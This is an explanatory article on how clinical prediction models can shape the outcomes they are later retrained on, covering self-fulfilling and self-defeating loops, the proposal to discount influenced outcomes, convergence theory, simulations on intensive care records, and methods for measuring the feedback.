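# Machine learning models that learn from the outcomes of their own decisions, and the discounting of outcomes those decisions shaped

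## How a prediction can produce the outcome it is later trained on

A predictive model estimates how likely an event is for a particular person or place, such as a patient's death in hospital, a borrower's default or a burglary on a particular street. Developers train the model on records of past cases whose outcomes they know, and retrain it from time to time on newer records because patients, borrowers and streets change. The model often affects the events it predicts, although standard training methods assume that it does not. People act on the prediction, their actions change what happens, and the changed outcome goes into the records for the next round of training.

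*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes a hypothetical intensive care patient, Chris, who is in a coma. Tests of brain activity indicate a poor outcome, meaning death or a lasting disorder of consciousness. The doctors therefore withdraw life support, and Chris dies. The prediction would have come true whether or not Chris could have recovered. If a model had made the prognosis, the hospital's database would now hold a record of Chris's test results, age and death. When the model was next retrained, that record would count as evidence that patients like Chris die.

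Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate a similar sequence with invented numbers. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%, so this patient and others with the same history go without it and die. The retrained model then predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. Better ECMO technology might have saved some of them by then, but there is no evidence of this in the data because none of them received the treatment.

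A prediction is self-fulfilling if people's response to it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if their response makes it less likely. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) draws the same contrast between mortality models, which can lead doctors to stop treatment, and readmission models, which can lead hospitals to arrange follow-up care that prevents readmission. Machine learning researchers call both effects "performative prediction". Which one occurs depends on how people respond, so a prediction of death that prompted more aggressive treatment would tend to be self-defeating.

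The records also need to be sorted into influenced and uninfluenced outcomes. An outcome is influenced if it followed a decision made with access to the model's prediction, meaning that the person deciding saw the prediction for that case or could have seen it. Otherwise it is uninfluenced. If a doctor saw the prediction and withdrew treatment, the outcome is influenced even if the doctor would have withdrawn treatment anyway. Human prognosis may still have shaped an uninfluenced outcome, since the term means only that the model played no role.

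A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, found that a poor neurological prognosis was a central reason for withdrawing treatment after severe brain injury. Withdrawal often came within days of admission, although prognosis in the first 72 hours is very uncertain. The review cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. It also cites cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal for organ donation and the patients later recovered well.

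### From a bank run to the hospital ward

The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is a fictional bank that is solvent on a Wednesday morning in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that leads to behaviour that makes it true. He warned that a "reign of error" follows, because the prophet can cite events as proof of having been right all along. A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", but the paper does not pursue it.

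Merton was mainly writing about racial discrimination. White unionists kept Black workers out of unions because they saw them as strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers with few options besides strikebreaking. In industries where unions began admitting Black workers, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which was evidence that exclusion had been causing it. To find out whether its predictions are right, a hospital likewise needs cases in which someone decided differently.

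*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) names four conditions for a prediction to fulfil itself. Someone must treat the prediction as credible, and someone must then use it. The predicted outcome must be sensitive to that use, as survival is to the removal of a ventilator, and must come about because of it. People can find a prediction credible without good evidence. Mertens describes monitors that display a predicted outcome directly, so staff can accept it without examining the patterns behind it.

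Merton's definition covers only predictions that start out false. King and Mertens drop that requirement, and Mertens illustrates why with two more hypothetical patients, Avery and Blake. Both receive a poor prognosis, and both die after doctors withdraw treatment. Avery would have died anyway, while Blake would have survived without severe disability. Mertens calls the prediction "operative" in Avery's case, because it changed only how death came about, and "transformative" in Blake's, because it changed the outcome. The difference matters for retraining a model because the database holds the same entry for both patients.

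Checking predictions against outcomes does not expose the mistake about Blake, because Blake's death matched the prognosis. King and Mertens illustrate the problem with police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots that are essentially random because of a software bug. One captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots, the patrols record more crime there, and the forecasts look sound. Another keeps patrols unchanged, notices that crime does not match the forecasts, and looks for the fault. Intensive care units that withdraw treatment on a poor prognosis are mostly in the first captain's position, though occasionally a patient keeps breathing after doctors remove the ventilator, and that survival is an error signal.

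Doctors who repeatedly see a prognosis come true may also come to trust it more. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. It does not depend on retraining, so changing how a model learns will not stop it.

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, listed "self-fulfilling prediction" among the medium-term risks of clinical AI. In their example, a model predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative instead of curative treatment, and the results reinforce what the model had learned. They expected this problem most in systems that developers update very often or that learn continuously.

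Safeguards seem to have lagged behind, though the evidence is thin. In *The PALLI-AI Framework*, Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026) tried out a reporting checklist on four published studies of AI in palliative care. None reported a safeguard against self-fulfilling prognosis, but one of the tools only helped with clinical documentation.

### The proposal to discount influenced outcomes

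In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (June 2026), the bioethicists Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether AI could help with disputes over futile treatment, meaning treatment that is unlikely to work or not worth pursuing. In two paragraphs on self-fulfilling prophecies, they suggest discounting outcomes that previous decisions have influenced, so that these outcomes have less statistical weight than others when the model learns. An influenced outcome would get a weight below 1, and a weight of 0 would exclude it.

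They accept that this leaves a smaller pool of data, which may limit what the model can learn. They add that large data sets may make it possible to identify decisions made without access to AI predictions, and cases in which patients received treatment despite a prediction of a poor outcome.

Prince and colleagues claim only that discounting may "partially" abate the concern, and that AI decisions might then be "only as problematic as self-fulfilling clinical predictions". Discounting does not address the self-fulfilling prognoses that doctors make themselves. Prince and colleagues give no formula, no value for the weight and no test of the idea on data or in simulation, and they describe the use of AI in futility decisions as largely theoretical so far.

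The proposal's wording is too broad to apply literally. Outcomes "influenced by previous decisions" would include the outcome of every patient in intensive care, since somebody decided to treat or to stop treating each of them. The proposal is workable if it covers only decisions made with access to the model's prediction. The text also shifts from giving such outcomes less weight to "preventing the use of self-fulfilling data", which amounts to a weight of 0. The comparison with human prognosis strictly holds only at 0, because at any higher weight some of the model's own influence stays in the training data.

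### Altered outcomes and missing outcomes

Discounting suits one kind of feedback much better than another. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) distinguishes the two with examples from lending. A bank that considers an applicant risky may grant the loan at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The decision changes the outcome before it is recorded, and if the bank retrains on that record, it creates an "outcome feedback loop". If the bank instead rejects the applicant, it never learns whether this person would have repaid, and its next model is trained only on people whom the previous one approved. The paper calls this an "ML model feedback loop". Here the decision determines which cases enter the training data, much as predictive policing software records crime only in the neighbourhoods that officers patrol.

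Records that have passed through such a gate may be perfectly accurate, but others are missing, and no choice of weights can supply the repayment record of a loan that was never made. A bank has to obtain the missing outcomes, for instance by lending to a few applicants it would normally refuse. Discounting addresses the other problem, in which the record exists but the decision has changed the outcome it contains.

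Pagan and colleagues point out that both loops can run in the same system. Intensive care has elements of each. The hospital records the death of every patient from whom it withdraws treatment, but it can't record how that patient would have fared with treatment, which is the outcome that matters to a family deciding whether to continue. The technical literature may be a poor guide here, because among the algorithmic fairness papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed, five dealt with the gate and only one dealt with altered outcomes.

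### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, alike in every relevant way, illustrates these distinctions with numbers. 20% of patients survive if treatment continues, and none survive if doctors withdraw it. Doctors had no prediction for 200 of the patients and withdrew treatment from 40% of them. For the other 800, doctors saw a prediction of poor survival and withdrew treatment from 90%.

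| | Patients | Treatment withdrawn | Treatment continued | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction available | 200 | 80 | 120 | 24 | 12% |
| Prediction shown | 800 | 720 | 80 | 16 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 40 | 4% |

A developer who retrains on all 1,000 records with equal weight will get a model that predicts 4% survival. Training on only the 200 uninfluenced cases gives 12%, which corresponds to an 88% risk of death without the model, meaning under ordinary practice in which no prediction is shown. This is still well below the 20% survival rate with treatment, because doctors at this hospital withdrew treatment from two in five patients before they saw any model's predictions. Giving influenced outcomes a weight of 0 therefore removes the effect of the model's predictions but not of the doctors' own pessimism, as Prince and colleagues' comparison with clinical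 prediction implies.

The 20% is the probability of the outcome if the patient is treated, whatever anyone predicted. A hospital that wants to know how its patients usually fare needs the 12%, but a doctor deciding whether to continue treatment needs the 20% and could do harm by confusing the two.

In the example, if the doctors in the 800 cases had acted as their colleagues did in the 200, they would have withdrawn treatment from 320 patients instead of 720. Of the 400 additional patients whose treatment they withdrew, 80 were like Blake and would have lived with treatment, and the other 320 would have died anyway. The database does not show which patients belong to which group.

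A simple discounting rule works poorly for the 80 patients whose doctors continued treatment despite the prediction. Sixteen of them (20%) survived, which is the correct survival rate with treatment. But a rule based only on whether doctors had seen the prediction would count these outcomes as influenced and discount them along with the 720 deaths that followed withdrawal. Prince and colleagues are right to single out such patients. At the invented hospital, the 80 can represent the rest because all 1,000 patients are alike. In a real unit, doctors who override a poor prediction have probably seen something hopeful in the patient, so survival among those they keep treating would overstate what treatment could do for the others.

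## How repeated retraining strengthens or weakens a prediction

### Finding the direction of the loop

Whether a model's predictions are self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends on whether people respond to a high predicted risk in ways that raise or lower that risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-defeating case in which US school districts predict which pupils may fail to graduate, then spend extra resources on those pupils to improve their chances.

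Within one intensive care unit, a single model can strengthen some of its predictions and weaken others. Balcarcel and colleagues object that models which ignore treatment assume a steady relationship between a patient's risk and the benefit of treatment. A high risk of death may mean that ECMO is futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, while a patient who has already had a transplant may benefit from it despite a high risk. Doctors might reasonably stop treatment in the first case and intensify it in the second. Across the whole unit the two effects could cancel out, leaving the death rate unchanged, so a hospital should examine how doctors respond to the predictions separately for each group of patients.

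### What naive retraining estimates

Let f(x) be the risk without the model for patients with characteristics x, such as age, diagnosis and test results. Let g(x, d) be their risk after doctors see a prediction d and act on it. At the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, f was an 88% risk of death and g was 98%. As d rises, g rises in a self-fulfilling loop and falls in a self-defeating one.

Naive retraining means fitting a new model to the recorded outcomes as though nobody had used the old one. Liley and colleagues explain in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) that this goes wrong because the old prediction is one of the causes of the recorded outcomes. Among patients of type x, the average recorded outcome is g(x, old prediction), and a model fitted to enough of these records will predict that average. (The paper uses the letters f and g for other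 things.)

The new prediction differs from f because it includes the effect of the doctors' response. It also goes out of date as soon as the hospital switches models, because doctors now see the new prediction and the risk becomes g(x, new prediction). Suppose a warning of 50% risk prompts care that cuts deaths to 30%. The retrained model predicts 30%, doctors are less alarmed, fewer patients get the extra care, and more than 30% die. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, since the model already estimates g accurately.

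### Two loops worked by hand

Take a group of patients of whom 80% die if doctors treat them and 100% die if doctors do not. Before the hospital had a model, doctors treated everyone in the group, so f is 80% and the first model correctly predicts 80%. Suppose that doctors who see a prediction d withhold treatment with probability d. A share 1 − d of the patients get treatment and face a risk of 0.8, and a share d go without and face a risk of 1:

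g = 0.8 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 0.8 + 0.2d

With the first model in use, the risk is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 96%. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 96%. The next two rounds of retraining give 99.2% and 99.84%, and the predictions approach 100%. The illness and the treatment have not changed, and treatment would still save one patient in five. Yet someone monitoring the model would see it improve, because its predictions for the patients it was used on were 16 percentage points too low in the first version, 3.2 points too low in the second, and 0.64 in the third.

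For a self-defeating loop, take patients with a 50% risk of a dangerous complication, which preventive treatment cuts to 10%. Doctors give the treatment with probability d:

g = 0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × d = 0.5 − 0.4d

With repeated retraining, the prediction moves from 50% to 30%, then 38%, 34.8% and 36.1%, and settles near 35.7%. A high prediction leads to more prevention, which lowers the recorded risk and therefore the next prediction. That lower prediction leads to less prevention, so the recorded risk rises again.

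Liley and colleagues assume that a high score brings preventive action, so they analyze this self-defeating kind of loop. They find that repeated retraining has a single fixed point and that the predictions oscillate. This is probably because, in the arithmetic above, if g falls as d rises, g can equal d at only one value, and a prediction above that value always leads to a new one below it.

### When retraining settles, and on what

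Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of this process in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest possible prediction error on the data its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on those data produces the same model. For a single group of patients, stability means that d = g(x, d), which holds at 100% in the first invented loop and at 35.7% in the second.

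Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable model if the data change only gradually as the model changes and if the measure of error is smooth and curves steeply enough around its minimum. The distance to the stable model then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

The slope of g is how much the risk changes when the prediction rises by one point. It is 0.2 in the first invented loop and −0.4 in the second, and retraining converges in both because the slopes are smaller than 1 in size. When doctors choose one of two actions with a probability equal to the prediction, the slope is the difference between the risks under the two actions, so it can't exceed 1 in size.

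Retraining has a different effect when treatment depends on a cut-off, as it often does in hospitals. Suppose doctors give the preventive treatment only to patients with a predicted risk of at least 40%. If the model predicts 50% for everyone, all the patients get the treatment, and 10% have the complication. The retrained model then predicts 10%, so nobody gets the treatment and the risk returns to 50%. The predictions alternate between 50% and 10% for as long as retraining continues. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar example, in which no stable model exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. It adds that such jumps are common in practice, though most earlier convergence proofs assumed that they do not occur.

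In a self-fulfilling loop, a cut-off can create two stable predictions instead of none. Balcarcel and colleagues' ECMO illustration, in which predicted survival falls from 9% to 0% under a cut-off of 10%, is a loop of this type. The reason for the cut-off is sensible, since ECMO uses a lot of resources and has serious complications. But suppose that ECMO would save 12% of these patients, and that the first model was fitted to a small sample. If the model estimated 11%, the patients would get ECMO and retraining would correct the estimate to 12%. If it estimated 9%, none of them would get ECMO, all would die, and a single retraining would lower the prediction to 0%, where it would stay. Both 0% and 12% are stable, and sampling error in the first model determines which one the model reaches.

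A stable prediction can therefore be a very bad guide to treatment. Once the prediction in the first loop reaches 100%, the model is perfectly calibrated, but the hospital is letting patients die whom it could save. The stable 35.7% in the second loop is also well calibrated, but it isn't the patient's risk under either decision, which is 50% without prevention and 10% with it. If another hospital bought this model and gave prevention only to patients with a predicted risk above 40%, it would leave the whole group untreated, and half would have the complication.

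Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the "performatively optimal" one, which has the lowest prediction error when each model is judged on the data its own use produces. A model can be either without being the other. In the second loop, the performatively optimal prediction under squared error is 38.9%, although only 34.4% of patients would then have the complication. The optimal prediction is slightly too high because overstating the risk gets more patients treated, and treated patients' outcomes are easier to predict.

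"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. In the self-fulfilling loop, the optimal prediction is a 100% risk of death, because users then withhold treatment from everyone and the model is never wrong. A hospital that searched for the optimal model instead of settling for a stable one would therefore also end up with a model that predicts certain death, and would get there sooner.

The theory also has no equivalent of f. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the standard framework never considers the case in which no model is in use, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one. The same paper shows that in some settings the developer can re-estimate f, instead of g, at each round, and the predictions then stay the same. However, a model that predicts f will not generally have the lowest error on the patients it is used on.

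### Strong feedback and stable signals

Most of this theory assumes that the model's influence is weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when it is strong. In Hardt's basic model, the new prediction equals a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, plus β times the prediction in use. Both invented loops have this form, with a stable signal of 0.8 and β = 0.2 in the first, and a stable signal of 0.5 and β = −0.4 in the second. The stable prediction is the stable signal divided by 1 − β, which gives 0.8 / 0.8 = 100% for the first loop and 0.5 / 1.4 = 35.7% for the second. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable prediction by β, so retraining converges only if β lies between −1 and 1.

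Three successive versions of a model can be used to calculate how strong the loop is. In the first invented loop, the prediction rose by 16 points and then by 3.2, so β = 3.2 / 16 = 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 × 80% from the second version's 96% recovers the original 80%. The method requires no record of who was treated, so old versions are worth archiving. But it assumes that each version was trained only on data from the one before, and that nothing else changed in between. Hardt shows that it fails if the stable part or β drifts over time. In intensive care both probably do, as treatments improve and as doctors come to trust a model more or less.

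Hardt's main result is that retraining converges, however strong the positive feedback is, if the model is regularised heavily enough. Regularisation is a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks are 90% due to an item's place in the display and 10% due to its quality. Repeated retraining would still eventually rank the items by quality.

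This helps with rankings but not much with probabilities because, as Hardt makes clear, only the ranking is preserved. In the first invented loop, a penalty of 0.4 would make the predictions settle at 66.7%, which is lower than the risk of death even if everyone is treated. A ranking may be enough for a video platform, but a family deciding whether to continue life support needs the probability itself.

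Even the ranking is reliable only if β is the same for everyone. Hardt's formula for the case where β varies implies that retraining can rank intensive care patients wrongly. Suppose patient A has a 50% risk of death with treatment and is certain to die without it, while patient B has a 60% risk either way. If doctors withhold treatment with a probability equal to the predicted risk, repeated retraining raises A's predicted risk to 100% and leaves B's at 60%. A has the better prognosis with treatment but is ranked as the higher risk, because withholding treatment raises only A's risk of death.

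*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) extends the theory to conformal prediction, a method of expressing uncertainty by giving each prediction a range that contains the true outcome a guaranteed share of the time. The paper finds that the measure of feedback strength that determines whether retraining converges also determines whether such guarantees are achievable. As that measure approaches 1, convergence slows, so a strong feedback loop may keep shifting a model's predictions for many rounds before they settle.

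### Simulations on intensive care records

The invented loops follow one group of patients and assume unlimited data. Several research teams have run similar loops on real hospital records, changing some recorded outcomes to imitate a model's effect.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a self-fulfilling loop. They used 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death, from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they changed the outcome to death, as if doctors had believed the prediction and switched to palliative care. When the model predicted survival for a patient who had died, they left the outcome unchanged, reasoning that treatment would not have saved the patient.

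When doctors followed every prediction, the false positive rate, meaning the share of survivors the model predicted would die, kept growing with each update. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, could stay steady in the meantime, so tracking it could miss the problem. A model trained on the earliest two years and never updated did worse than one updated every year on unaltered outcomes, but better than one updated every year on outcomes that its own mistakes had altered.

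The false positive rate rose much more slowly when simulated doctors followed only some of the predictions. The invented self-fulfilling loop behaves similarly. If doctors withhold treatment half as often at any given prediction, the next risk is 0.8 + 0.1d, and the predictions settle at 88.9% instead of 100%. Adam and colleagues also tried making the doctors' trust depend on the model's current false positive rate. This slowed the loop for one type of model but not for another, whose alarm threshold rose so quickly that the model looked better on its original training data and the doctors trusted it more.

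In a follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death comes true, and examined how a developer's choices affect the damage. The threshold with the best initial score on MIMIC-IV, by a common measure of accuracy, had a false positive rate of 19%, but a slightly less accurate threshold with a rate of 9% gave a better model in the long run. The damage was greatest in flexible models. A network with four hidden layers beat logistic regression when the outcomes were clean, but at a false positive rate of 20% it deteriorated much faster because it could fit the false deaths more closely. Regularisation slowed the damage substantially, which fits Hardt's later theory.

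The follow-up is also relevant to silent trials, a common safeguard in which a hospital runs a model on new patients without showing anyone the predictions. These trials can test accuracy but can't reveal a feedback loop, because nobody is responding to the predictions.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated a loop in the opposite direction, using 130,000 intensive care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston. To simulate alarms that saved lives, they changed the outcome to survival for a fraction of the deaths the model correctly predicted. After each retraining, they adjusted the alarm threshold so that the model still caught 90% of deaths, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm. The model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining.

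An earlier preprint of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives more detail on the Boston data. The team divided the records into ten periods and retrained the model after each, leaving earlier changes to the outcomes in place. When only 5% of correct alarms prevented a death, one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. False alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings, much as it does in the invented self-defeating loop. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

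These losses seem large for such a small change to the data. They may be partly because the main simulations also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients correctly predicted to survive, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model rated them low-risk. Deaths among apparently low-risk patients reduce specificity especially sharply here, because the threshold has to drop a long way to flag them.

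Evidence from a working system suggests a milder effect. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examined CHARTwatch, which has warned of patient deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. The researchers reviewed 100 consecutive alerts, used the findings to set up a retraining simulation, and judged that a 10% rate of successful intervention was closest to reality. In the simulation, the AUC changed by less than 2% at any one retraining, although the changes added up over time. The study covered only one hospital and one model, but its simulation settings were based on observation.

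The two research groups disagree about which loop matters. Vaid and colleagues consider the self-fulfilling simulations unrealistic because they depend on doctors rigidly obeying mistaken predictions. Adam and colleagues regard deaths averted by correct alarms as a separate problem that needs separate methods. Both loops can occur, and a retrained model overestimates the risk of death after a self-fulfilling loop and underestimates it after a self-defeating one.

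One model can also affect another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney alarms succeeded, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, although no doctor had seen its predictions.

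### Retraining on all the history or only on recent data

A developer can retrain on all the hospital's records or only on the latest ones. The invented loops above used only the latest. The table compares the two policies, assuming each round adds as many patients as the original data contained.

| Retrainings | Self-fulfilling, latest data only | Self-fulfilling, all data | Self-defeating, latest data only | Self-defeating, all data |
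|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 96% | 88% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 91.2% | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 94.1% | 36.1% | 36.8% |

Keeping the old data slows the self-fulfilling loop and removes the swings from the self-defeating one, but each loop still ends up where it would have without that data. After ten retrainings on all the data, the self-fulfilling prediction has reached 96.8% and is still rising, because records from before the model was in use make up a shrinking share of the data.

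In 2020 simulations on real hospital records, Adam and colleagues found that refitting on all the data, including the original training set, raised the false positive rate least, while refitting on the past year alone was among the worst options. Earlier research that ignored feedback had recommended refitting on the past year at the same hospital, because such a model adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. In a 2022 follow-up on income data, frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones as long as the developer kept all the data. Frequent updates were significantly worse when a sliding window dropped older records.

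As a rough example, if 90% of patients would survive and the model wrongly predicts death for 10% of those survivors, 9% of the outcomes in the new data are false deaths. The share is still 9% in a training window that contains only new data, but it falls to 6% if the developer keeps the original records and has collected twice as many new ones.

The drawback of old records is that they describe past patients and treatments. A model that still learns from ECMO results from ten years ago will underestimate how well ECMO works now. Keeping old records is in effect a crude way to discount influenced outcomes, and its effect shrinks every year.

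A steady supply of new outcomes that the predictions did not influence would avoid that decay, but only if those outcomes carry enough weight. Hardt proves that when language models train partly on text from earlier models, any fixed share of fresh human text brings them back to the human distribution. A small share does less in the hospital loop, because each round of predictions causes new deaths instead of copying old errors. If doctors in the self-fulfilling loop handled a tenth of cases without the prediction, and the developer gave every recent case equal weight, the predictions would settle at 97.6% instead of 100%, still far above the 80% risk without the model.

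## Measuring how far decisions have shaped the recorded outcomes

Developers who discount influenced outcomes lose data, so it helps to measure the influence first. If doctors ignore a model's predictions, the outcomes that follow are as useful for training as any others. To measure the influence, researchers compare what happened to patients with what would have happened under a different decision. No single patient's record shows that difference, but researchers can estimate its average across a group.

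At the invented hospital, seeing a prediction led doctors to withdraw treatment from an extra 50% of patients, and one in five of those patients died as a result. The predictions therefore added 50% × 20%, or 10 percentage points, to the death rate. A hospital could detect this combined effect by changing the predictions slightly at random and checking whether outcomes change. Comparing similar patients who did and did not stay on treatment would give only the effect of the decision on the outcome (the 20%). The hospital would need separate evidence for the effect of the prediction on the decision (the 50%).

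### Adding noise to the predictions

The random method comes from Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*. Their example is a search engine that labels some results "newsy", partly because people click on them a lot. It displays those results more prominently, people click on them even more, and the model rates them as newsier still. Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between the model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any. A correlation between today's and tomorrow's predictions proves nothing, since the two nearly always agree closely anyway. Switching the model off from time to time would be ideal, but other software may depend on it. They therefore leave it on and add noise:

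1. Compute each prediction as usual, add a small random number, and publish the sum. Keep a record of the random number.
2. In the next period, record the model's new prediction for the same case.
3. Estimate what the new prediction would be on average, given the old one, and subtract that. This removes much of the variation that has nothing to do with the noise.
4. Check whether what remains rises or falls with the noise. If it does, there is feedback, because the noise can reach the next prediction only through the effects of publishing the last one.

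In the simplest case, the strength of the feedback is the covariance of the new predictions with the noise, divided by the variance of the noise. A result of 0.2 means raising a published prediction by 10 points raises the next one by 2. Precision depends on the size of the noise relative to the natural variation in the predictions, so halving the noise requires four times as many cases for the same precision. A more general version fits a curve, which can include a jump where people act on a cut-off.

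The curve shows how feedback varies with the prediction, but not the overall level of feedback. If the presence of a model raised every patient's risk by five points, whatever it predicted, this method would not detect the increase. Estimating the risk patients would face without the model therefore requires a further assumption about that level.

Wager and colleagues ran a pilot on a classifier from a working search engine, which was about to become more closely linked to other predictive systems. They used artificial feedback rather than measuring live feedback. They fitted the classifier to half of about 100,000 records from old log files and added feedback to the other half with about six rules. A typical rule increased one of the model's inputs by a random amount if that input was already high and the last published prediction was above 50%. Over five simulated periods, they added noise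 that would typically move a prediction of 50% by about 2.5 points.

The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The researchers had specified in advance where to look for a jump. The average feedback was smaller than the classifier's noise, so the method might detect a feedback loop before the loop does much harm.

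This method would be harder to use in an intensive care unit. A search engine can score the same web page every day, but a hospital cannot score a patient who has died, so it would have to compare the noise with the outcomes themselves. In the invented self-fulfilling loop, the first model predicts an 80% risk of death. If doctors saw 85% for a random half of the patients and 75% for the others, 97% and 95% would die, respectively. The hospital would need about 3,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If it changed the predictions by one point instead of five, it would need about 75,000. It would also be showing doctors numbers it knew were wrong while they decided whether to continue life support.

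### Comparing similar patients

Many of the deaths in hospital records follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. According to *Burying our mistakes* (2020), this is true of as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury.

A raw comparison of these patients with everyone else would be badly misleading, because many of them would have died whatever the doctors did. *Patient and hospital characteristics associated with do-not-resuscitate/do-not-intubate orders* (2023) covers 114,825 stroke patients in Taiwan. Those with an order against resuscitation or intubation were 78 years old on average, compared with 67 for the others, and their median score on a standard scale of stroke severity was 20, compared with 5.

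When doctors withdraw treatment from a patient, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had continued it. Researchers usually estimate this using a propensity score, which here is the estimated probability that doctors would withdraw treatment from a patient with given characteristics. They pair each patient who had treatment withdrawn with one who had a similar score but stayed on treatment, and use the second patient's outcome in place of the unobserved one. This works only if the score includes everything that affected both the decision and the patient's outcome.

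#### Brain haemorrhage

Some of the earlier evidence concerns do-not-resuscitate orders, which formally instruct staff only to withhold resuscitation if the heart stops. Brizzi, Abul-Kasim and colleagues (2012) note in *Early do-not-resuscitate orders in intracerebral haemorrhage* that North American studies had linked early orders to higher mortality after brain haemorrhage. That link could be due to the severity of the haemorrhages alone.

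Better evidence comes from one English centre, where survival improved markedly after staff introduced a standard set of early treatments. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* that a fall in do-not-resuscitate orders during the first 24 hours accounted for the improvement. Because this compares care before and after the change, it does not depend on finding a match for each patient whom doctors gave up on. But if the new treatments made patients look healthier, doctors would have written fewer orders for that reason, and the fall in orders would be partly a result of the improvement.

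Witsch, Siegerink and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage*, call the distortion "withdrawal of care bias" and say its size is hard to determine. Conventional prognosis overestimated mortality by 45% in the fully treated patients used to develop the max-ICH score, but excluding patients whose care was limited early probably also excluded many of the sickest.

#### Cardiac arrest

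Matching is easier for cardiac arrest because doctors in some places hardly ever withdraw treatment. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, began with 497 patients from two international trials. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from all of them more than 72 hours after the arrest because of a poor neurological prognosis. The researchers looked for matches among 1,220 patients from South Korean and Italian studies in which doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment.

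The propensity score used 11 variables for the Korean comparison and 7 for the Italian one, including age, the time until the heart restarted and whether anyone saw the collapse. Each pair also had to match on the number of unfavourable signs from the European guidelines, which treat two or more as predicting a poor outcome. A good outcome meant independence in basic daily activities after six months.

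| Patients compared | Pairs | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome with continued treatment | Severe disability with continued treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korean matches | 133 | 0 | 0 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italian matches | 69 | 0 | 0 | 17 (25%) |
| All patients, Korean matches | 298 | 1 | 55 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| All patients, Italian matches | 166 | 0 | 43 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

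Among patients with at least two signs, continued treatment led to no good outcomes, but it did keep some people alive with severe disabilities. Withdrawing treatment in this group would therefore give self-fulfilled outcomes to a model learning to predict death, but not to one learning to predict a good recovery.

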